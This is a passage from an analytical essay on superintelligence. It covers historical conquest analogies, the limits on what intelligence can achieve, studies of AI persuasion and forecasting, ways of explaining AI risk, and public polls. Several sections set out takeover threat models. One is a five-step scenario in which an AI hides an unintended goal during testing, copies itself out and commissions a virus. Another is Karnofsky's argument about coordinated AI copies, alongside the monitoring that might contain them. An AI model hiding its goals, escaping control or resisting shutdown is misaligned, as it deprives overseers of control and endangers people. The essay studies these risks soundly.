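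A real acceleration wouldn't be this even. Software and mathematics could speed up far more than tenfold, while trees and children would take about as long to grow as they do now, and slow-acting drugs about as long to test. Inventions would arrive in a different order, and some that depend on slow experiments might not arrive at all. People would also have AI to help them respond, so diplomats might work faster than they did in the 1960s. Talking about "a century's worth" of progress also assumes that each year brings an equal amount, and nobody knows how to measure that. The comparison is most useful for asking which institutions would fail if events came faster, and that use doesn't depend on whether the speedup is tenfold or threefold.

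### Cortés and Pizarro

Unlike the other comparisons, the European conquests of the sixteenth century were actual struggles for power between groups of people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, used them to argue that a small group with somewhat better technology and experience can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. If this is the right precedent, an AI system wouldn't have to be as far ahead of us as we are of ants to take over.

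Historians object that this version leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses the role of indigenous allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who hated Aztec rule besieged the capital alongside the Spaniards. Smallpox had already killed a large part of its population, including an emperor. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. The conquests also took longer than the famous dates suggest, since an independent Inca state held out until 1572.

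Selection bias is also a problem. People remember Cortés because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons, and only four survived. Even Cortés nearly failed in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his soldiers.

The objection about disease is the strongest, because an AI system would have no such accidental help. Kokotajlo's third example is a partial answer. Afonso de Albuquerque captured the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men, and epidemics gave the Portuguese no comparable advantage in Asia. But the Portuguese took ports, which they could supply and defend by sea, and never ruled most of the region.

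The objection about allies may make the comparison more worrying. Cortés didn't need to defeat all of Mexico, because he could offer some of its people a way to defeat the others. The Tlaxcalans, who joined him, could hardly have foreseen what Spanish rule would become. An AI system might likewise get help from people who hoped to gain by it. But it would need to be good at persuasion and politics, not just at mathematics.

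### Listing abilities instead

All five comparisons group several abilities together as "capability", and much of the disagreement about them is over which abilities to include. People can avoid this by naming the abilities they mean instead of saying "intelligence". The table gives four examples.

| Ability | What a person can do | What far greater ability might look like | What would count as evidence |
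|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns | Infer from symptoms what is wrong with a patient | Find the cause of a disease in records that specialists have studied for years | The cause is confirmed in new patients |
| Working out consequences | Calculate whether a bridge will stand | Predict a drug's side effects before anyone makes it | Later trials find the predicted effects |
| Planning | Organise the opening of a hospital | Organise a thousand such projects that share staff and suppliers | The projects succeed even after unexpected delays |
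| Influencing people | Persuade a colleague to change a decision | Persuade most people to act against their own interests | Controlled experiments with real stakes |

Someone can believe one row of the list and doubt the next, but it is hard to accept only part of the gorilla comparison. The list also makes limits easier to see. For example, a system that is superb at finding patterns still can't find one that the data don't contain.

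A list of abilities can be incomplete, because it can't include any that people haven't thought of. It can also hide how much the abilities depend on one another. Most plans rely on predictions about how people will react, so a system that was brilliant at planning but poor at predicting people might produce an otherwise flawless schedule that failed because somebody refused to follow it. A system that was brilliant at both could be far more effective than either row of the table suggests.

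## How much could far greater intelligence achieve in the world?

Far greater intelligence could achieve a lot where progress is slow because nobody has had the right idea, but it would help much less where people have to wait for experiments, lack data or need someone else's consent. The known limits of physics and mathematics rarely settle which goals are out of reach. There is now some evidence about how much better than the best humans it is possible to be. In 2026, AI persuaded people in text chats better than experts did, but it was only about as good as the best human forecasters.

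### Returns to intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people today can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have improved, not their brains. Capability doesn't automatically bring power. For example, a brilliant engineer can't build bridges while in prison.

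In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses an idea from economics to relate intelligence to what it can achieve. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, more pilots will hardly help. He suggests asking how much more people could achieve in a given field if they added intelligence and every other input stayed the same. Economists would call the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. Amodei lists five things that could limit even his "country of geniuses".

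| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Invent a test on cells that replaces one on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Hardly at all, as far as prediction goes |
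| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Make trials cheaper, or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back severely at first and less as time passes, because AI can work on the obstacles themselves. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that even this is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is true, but some of them may still be unavoidable.

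Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that making them depends on skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

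Hindsight makes the CRISPR example seem stronger than it is, because a cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to pick CRISPR out from thousands of other oddities in bacteria. Successful researchers also attract money and good students, so their repeated success isn't only due to skill. Still, 25 years is a long time to overlook something in published papers, and an AI system that could read all of them might well overlook less.

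### What physics and mathematics rule out

Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit that would apply to any intelligent system:

- Physics: signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- Real time: if nobody can simulate an organism or an economy precisely enough, an experiment on it takes as long as it takes.
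- Physical manipulation: some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite space and energy, and building the others still takes time and materials.
- Observation and control: measurements have finite precision, and nobody ever has all the relevant facts.
- Complexity: some problems need so much computation that no computer could solve every case.
- Logic: some mathematical questions have no answer that any program could find.

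They admit that it is hard to tell from this list whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. Most of the limits are far beyond anything people want to do. For example, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that ran on the brain's 20 watts and reached this limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, at least a million times the usual estimates of how many signals pass between a brain's neurons each second.

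Limits on computation are often just as remote, because they apply to the worst case. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Yet in 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. A delivery company would be happy with a route 1% longer than the best, which is much easier to find.

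The list settles little, as ageing shows. Nothing on it forbids a human body from lasting 150 years, and Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200. But turtles show only that evolution could produce a long-lived animal, not that anyone could make an existing human live longer. And even if researchers found a treatment that doubled the human lifespan, they might have to wait decades to be sure it worked. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that trials could be short. But researchers would first have to check that the marker predicts how long people live, and they could do that quickly only in short-lived animals.

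### How far ahead can anyone predict?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If you measure the system's state with an initial error of δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/τ)

where τ is the system's characteristic time, in which errors grow about 2.7-fold. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size you can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

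T = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If your measurements are a thousand times more precise than the forecast has to be, the horizon is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, characteristic times. A superintelligence that built instruments a thousand times better than yours would gain another 6.9, which is about two weeks if the characteristic time is two days. Instruments a million times better than yours would add about four weeks, and instruments a billion times better would add about six. More computing power wouldn't help once measurement error was the limit.

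How much this matters depends on τ, the system's characteristic time. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but their τ is about five million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Nobody has a reliable value of τ for politics or knows whether the formula applies there.

An agent can also steer what it can't predict. You can't say where a broom balanced upright on your hand will be leaning in a minute, but you can keep it up by moving your hand whenever it starts to fall. If you make a correction every quarter of a characteristic time, an error grows by only 28% between corrections. Chaos can even make steering take less effort, since a small push now has a large effect later. The motion of a spacecraft between the Earth, the Moon and the Sun is hard to predict for the same reason as that of Amodei's three orbiting bodies. In the 1980s, NASA used that sensitivity to send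 an old satellite, ISEE-3, past a comet with the little fuel it had left.

Steering, unlike prediction, requires the power to intervene repeatedly and in time. NASA had a radio link to the satellite, and nobody was pushing the satellite the other way. An AI system trying to steer an election would need ways to reach voters, and it would compete with parties, newspapers and perhaps other AI systems. So a limit on prediction doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak, but the reply works only for a system that already has some power.

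### When waiting sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments to finish. Faster thinking shortens only the nine years.

| Thinking speed | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Project is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years | – |
| 10 times human | 0.9 years | 1 year | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
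| 100 times human | 0.09 years | 1 year | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 times |

If a fraction w of a project's time is spent waiting and the rest is spent thinking, making the thinking s times faster makes the whole project 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. This speedup can never exceed 1/w, so if half the time is spent waiting, even unlimited thinking speed only doubles the pace.

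A more intelligent researcher could often shorten the waiting time, which the calculation treats as fixed. Suppose the year of waiting consists of twelve month-long experiments to find the highest safe dose of a drug among 4,096 possible doses. Testing the middle dose each time halves the range, so finding the answer takes twelve rounds. Someone who tested 15 evenly spaced doses at once would cut the range to a sixteenth each month and finish in three months. The project could then be up to 40 times faster, but it would require 45 experiments instead of 12. A researcher who could work out beforehand that only 64 of the doses were plausible would need six months, even testing one at a time.

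Better ideas can shorten trials too. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so showing that they do anything takes a huge number of patients. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

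Some waiting is unavoidable. A trial that has to show that patients are still alive after five years takes five years, however many patients take part. Amodei's forecasts reflect this. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one, although both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold. These views are consistent if each discovery takes about two years of unavoidable experiments. No number of AI systems could then finish a discovery in one year, but they could finish a thousand in two years by working on them at the same time, if the discoveries didn't depend on one another and somebody paid for a thousand laboratories.

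The same formula applies to any part of a job that AI leaves to people. Suppose writing code is half the work behind a new program, and the other half is deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the team finishes the program only 1.8 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks for the whole economy, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

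### Are people already close to the limit?

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that an unpredictable environment limits what intelligence can do, but replies that this doesn't show humans are near the limit. He looks at how human experts become good at their work to judge how much room for improvement is left.

Sotala treats expertise as skill at predicting which action will work. Experts store patterns from earlier cases and match new situations to them. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there.

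People build up these patterns through practice with good feedback, which many professions don't provide. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants were among those who performed well, while clinical psychologists, judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts were among those who performed badly. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a parole officer may never learn what would have happened if a prisoner who stayed in prison had been released.

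This suggests that there is room to outperform humans in the jobs where human experts do badly. But an AI system would have the same trouble getting feedback. Even if it learned from every parole decision in a country rather than a few hundred, it couldn't observe what prisoners who were denied parole would have done if released. And stockbrokers may do badly because prices are close to unpredictable, in which case neither more feedback nor more intelligence would help much.

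Narayanan and Kapoor think this second explanation applies widely. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they don't think AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. In their view, the main biological limit on people is speed, which matters in chess and in controlling a nuclear reactor but not in most work. They also think that in many other areas chance causes a high "irreducible error", and that people's performance is already close to that limit.

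"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper acknowledges that these predictions are not fully precise, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

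The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be saying that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and disputes that view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. "Meaningless" is closer to their position than "impossible", since they expect capabilities to keep rising. Their comparison between AI and people with AI also has an awkward consequence, as their own chess example shows. A grandmaster with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, so the pair is as strong as the engine only because the grandmaster contributes nothing.

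### Persuasion: AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

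| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

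The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

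AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

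In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. They had already written that getting people to give up a £20 bonus to charity was a poor test of persuading them against their own interests, since people give to charity voluntarily. Giving up £1 is an even smaller sacrifice. A proper test would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to try to talk people into acting against their own interests.

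The results count against the broader claim that human persuasion is near its ceiling. They also suggest that speed matters in political conversation, not just in a few special tasks such as reactor control. But the AI's lead is much smaller than a chess engine's. The coached debaters achieved about 70% of the AI's effect, and nobody tested a team of debaters who shared the typing and had a file of prepared facts.

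The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither detectably affected a new decision about donating after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger.

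### Forecasting: roughly level

AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, but nobody has shown that it forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

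ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about how a published data series, such as a share price, will change. AI systems are well suited to these because they can quickly look up how often similar changes have happened. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In April, Good Judgment objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that claims of parity between AI and superforecasters relied on the first kind, and that superforecasters still had their widest lead on the second. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection was reasonable at the time. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on the second kind too.

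Another weakness of the comparison is that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems answer the same fifty or so questions about world events at the same time. Metaculus enters standard AI models itself, and the best of them came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Systems built specially for forecasting do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans, in the most recent Cup completed by July. It was about 40th in the next one, which was still running. With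 only about fifty questions, luck plays a large part in any one result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for parity, so the record so far doesn't contradict it. Astral Codex Ten calls forecasting "a great test case", because if people really are near the limit, AI should improve until it matches the best humans and then level off. If it keeps improving, the case for a ceiling in other fields weakens too. The blog predicted that we would have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

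The founder of one AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Nobody seems to have checked this independently. Asked whether the system could grow the $2 million by the same multiple, to more than $100 billion, he said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money, his system had already taken it, and other people's systems had started to compete for the rest. If his account is true, the returns to better forecasting fell sharply even though the system had become no worse at forecasting.

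## How can the risk be explained when the outcome cannot be described in detail?

People who warn about superintelligence can tell one detailed story of a disaster, predict the outcome without saying how it would happen, or argue that AI would be dangerous even if it were no smarter than we are. The third approach is the easiest to defend because it assumes the least about AI's future abilities. Nobody seems to have tested which approach people understand best.

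### The dilemma of detail

If you ask how an AI system could kill everyone, you may get a story involving a date, a laboratory and a virus. It will sound like a film plot, and events almost certainly won't happen in exactly that way. Or you may be told that the system would find a way because it would be much smarter than us. That answer sounds empty, and it is hard to know which part to doubt.

Listeners may still fill in the missing details from films. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about AI. But his main worry was losing his job, and he didn't need a film to describe self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

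A detailed story is also less likely than it sounds. According to the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) ≤ P(A)

The table applies the rule to a story with five steps. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
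| A company trains an AI system that has a goal nobody intended | 70% | 70% |
| The system hides this during testing | 60% | 42% |
| It copies itself to computers outside the company | 50% | 21% |
| It pays a laboratory to make a virus | 30% | 6.3% |
| The virus spreads before anyone can stop it | 40% | 2.5% |

No step has a chance below 30%, yet the whole story has a chance of only about one in 40.

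A disaster is more likely than this one story, because it could happen in other ways. If there were 20 stories, each as likely as this one, and no two could both come true, the chance that one of them would come true would be about 50%. Showing that a particular story is improbable is therefore little evidence that the total risk is low. But the stories may share steps. If all 20 begin with an unintended goal, their combined chance can't exceed the 70% chance of that first step, and a company that prevented it would prevent all of them.

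People often find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail can't make it more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

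A writer who adds details to a story about AI may therefore make it more convincing but less likely. Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people broke the conjunction rule when they were asked for percentages, but only 25% did when they were asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. Writers could likewise say in how many of 100 possible futures they expect their story to come true.

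### A detailed scenario

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is the best-known attempt to describe the full course of events. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they are far better at it than people. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

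Writing in this much detail forces authors to fill gaps that a general warning can leave open, such as who knows about a dangerous test result and why they don't act on it. Readers who disagree can point to the month in the story where they stop believing it. Outsiders can also check the early parts against events, as Todd has done, with mixed results.

The best objection is that readers will judge the whole argument by details that hardly matter to it. Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out, but if 2027 ends without a superintelligence, many people will conclude that he was wrong about the danger as well as the date. The plot is also subject to Vinge's problem, because humans had to invent the superintelligence's plan. A reader who spots a way to stop the biological attack may feel safer without good reason, since a more capable system might have chosen another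 plan.

Scenarios are still useful if readers treat them like earthquake drills. A city that rehearses for an earthquake has to pick an epicentre, and the real one will almost certainly be somewhere else. The drill is worthwhile because hospitals need generators wherever the earthquake strikes. Similarly, the most informative parts of *AI 2027* are those whose lessons would still apply if the dates, companies and weapons were different.

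### Predicting the outcome but not the route

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the second approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare their prediction to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

As with Deep Blue, a prediction like this normally depends on knowing the system's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't need to know it, because a system with almost any goal could achieve more of it with more energy and materials, and would be safer without people who might switch it off or build a rival. They conclude that humanity would die if a superintelligence had almost any goal, even if it didn't hate us. Their book includes a detailed story about an AI called Sable, but they present it as an illustration and expect real events to go differently.

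Critics call the prediction untestable. If today's systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that those systems aren't capable enough yet or are only pretending. It is hard to see what could prove the prediction wrong before it was too late to matter. An optimist could likewise predict that a superintelligence would find some way to make everyone happy, though nobody can say how. Great ability supports both predictions equally well, so the disagreement is entirely about what the system would want.

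This objection applies to the final prediction but not to the whole argument, because researchers can test several of the argument's premises on weaker systems. They can check whether training produces goals that nobody intended, whether systems resist being switched off mid-task, and whether a method that corrects one generation of systems still works on the next. Good results on all three wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would be safe, but they should make Yudkowsky and Soares less confident. Their case would be much easier to judge if they said in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much.

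### Danger without superiority

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to explain the risk without assuming superintelligence. He asks what would happen if there were a great many AI systems only about as capable as people.

There could be a great many copies of an AI system, because training one takes far more computation than running it. For illustration, if training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, each copy needs about 3 × 10^21 calculations a year. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, nearly as many as there are people in the United States. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million.

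These copies could write software, earn money, break into computers and pay people to do physical work for them. Karnofsky argues that if they all turned against humanity, they could win using only plans that a person could have thought of. The argument therefore avoids Vinge's problem, since readers already know what a capable person can do. It is also closer to experience, because AI agents that were not vastly superior to humans did real harm in several incidents in 2026.

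This advantage is easy to lose, as an introductory article by AISafety.info shows. The article also explains how easily AI systems could copy themselves, and it tells no disaster story. But it adds greater size, speed and quality of thought, and ends with "thousands or millions of supergeniuses" in perfect coordination. A reader who doubts that AI will produce supergeniuses can dismiss that picture but would still have to answer Karnofsky's argument.

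The best objection is that numbers alone don't create a common purpose. Three hundred million people don't overthrow a government just because they outnumber its army. The copies would need to share an aim that their owners hadn't given them, and organise around it on computers their owners control. A company could keep groups of copies apart, record their messages and have a different AI system watch them. The company would also have to choose to run that many copies rather than use its computers to train the next model.

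Karnofsky's defenders can reply that identical copies of an AI might agree more easily than people do, and that companies will want the copies to work together because they are more useful that way. This makes coordination plausible, but it doesn't explain why the copies would be hostile. *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument about AI's goals just as much. Karnofsky's version lets people discuss those goals without first settling how much more capable than humans AI could become, though people would also have a better chance of stopping systems no smarter than themselves.

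### What audiences think superintelligence is

The most detailed poll on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", for example by diagnosing patients as well as specialist doctors. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for example by outmanoeuvring human organisations.

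| Respondents' view | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Competing with other countries is a good reason to develop it | 60% | 59% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to | 63% | 65% |
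| AI improving itself outside human control is a good reason not to | 59% | 64% |

Support for a permanent ban was much higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but we can't tell from the poll whether greater ability was the reason. Every respondent read both descriptions, which also differed in other ways. The description of superhuman AI said that it might follow expert-level AI within weeks and that critics warn of "extreme" risks, while the risks were described only as "significant" for expert-level AI. Where the pollsters offered nearly the same reason for or against both kinds of AI, the answers hardly changed.

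Some respondents may also have misread the questions. About 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few people may really think so, but others probably saw the word "extinction" and chose "bad".

Among people who scored high on a quiz about current AI, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. This is only weak evidence that people worry more as they learn more, because the quiz included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct. People who think AI is dangerous would tend to get those questions right even if they knew little else about it.

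Hardin reports that Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, so it includes about 11% who were happy with normal business development, as well as people who were ambivalent or unsure. The 64% in the table is a fairer summary and still a clear majority.

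Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes its survey as the first large public survey on such systems, to the institute's knowledge. There was at least one earlier poll. In September 2023, YouGov questioned 1,118 Americans for a think tank, the AI Policy Institute, and 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. That is close to the 64% in the institute's survey, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the two figures don't show that opinion stayed the same. Vox also explained superintelligent AI as "a system that is smarter than humans" and treated it as equivalent to AGI.

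Newer polls mostly concern AI in general. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports much higher figures for more familiar dangers, with 73% for hacking and 65% for the loss of many jobs. People may find extinction harder to picture or think it less likely, but the poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and a larger share worried about people using it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

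Answers about policy seem to depend heavily on the options offered. Very few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. In the same week, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico whether to pause development to reduce the risks, and 48% were in favour and 31% against, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the Bryson Gillette poll a year earlier, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. These answers don't contradict each other, because "stop", "pause" and "pause until it is safe" are different policies, but a campaigner or a company could cite only the figure that suited it.

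We can't tell from these polls whether the word "superintelligence" itself affects people's opinions. To find out, pollsters would have to divide people into groups at random and ask each group the same question with a different phrase: "superintelligence", "AI that is far more capable than any human" or "AI that outperforms experts at most jobs". Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Most pollsters who used the idea explained it first, so we don't know what people think the word means without an explanation.

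Researchers could compare a detailed scenario, a bare prediction and Karnofsky's argument by adapting the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answer questions, including a group on losing control of AI, and write about AI in their own words. They then read a briefing that describes AI in more or less human terms, and do both tasks again. The experiment varies how human AI sounds rather than how capable it sounds.

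Without evidence of how the word "superintelligence" affects people, anyone predicting its effect is guessing. After President Trump ordered US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) reported that Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, said "super" sounds far more worrying. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* warns instead that the word could make users check a chatbot's answers less carefully, because it suggests that the system knows better than they do. Both could be right, since the same person might trust today's chatbot too much and fear its successor.

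### Selling superintelligence

Meta was using the word "superintelligence" in its marketing before the US government adopted it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's vision was "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", as Forrester's *Meta* reports. When he used the word again in September 2026 to launch a service that helps businesses use AI, people on X accused him of copying Trump, although he had been using it for more than a year. indy100's *Mark Zuckerberg ripped for copying word Trump promoted* collects their jokes.

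In late October, he described Muse, Meta's AI assistant, as the way to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Meta was selling shares at the time as part of a plan to raise nearly $100 billion.

Microsoft prefers the term "humanist superintelligence". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces the phrase to Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI work. He uses it for AI that far exceeds human performance but stays "in service of people". This definition specifies a purpose, but not which tasks the system must do or how much better than people it must be.

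According to a CNBC report that Tom's Guide summarises, Zuckerberg and Musk said "super intelligence" on earnings calls in autumn 2026, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". Companies' written documents may use different terms from their leaders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeats a claim that all three companies used the new term in their earnings releases, and calls this a coordinated attempt to justify more spending. Its only source for the change is a Yahoo Finance social media post, which doesn't mention coordination.

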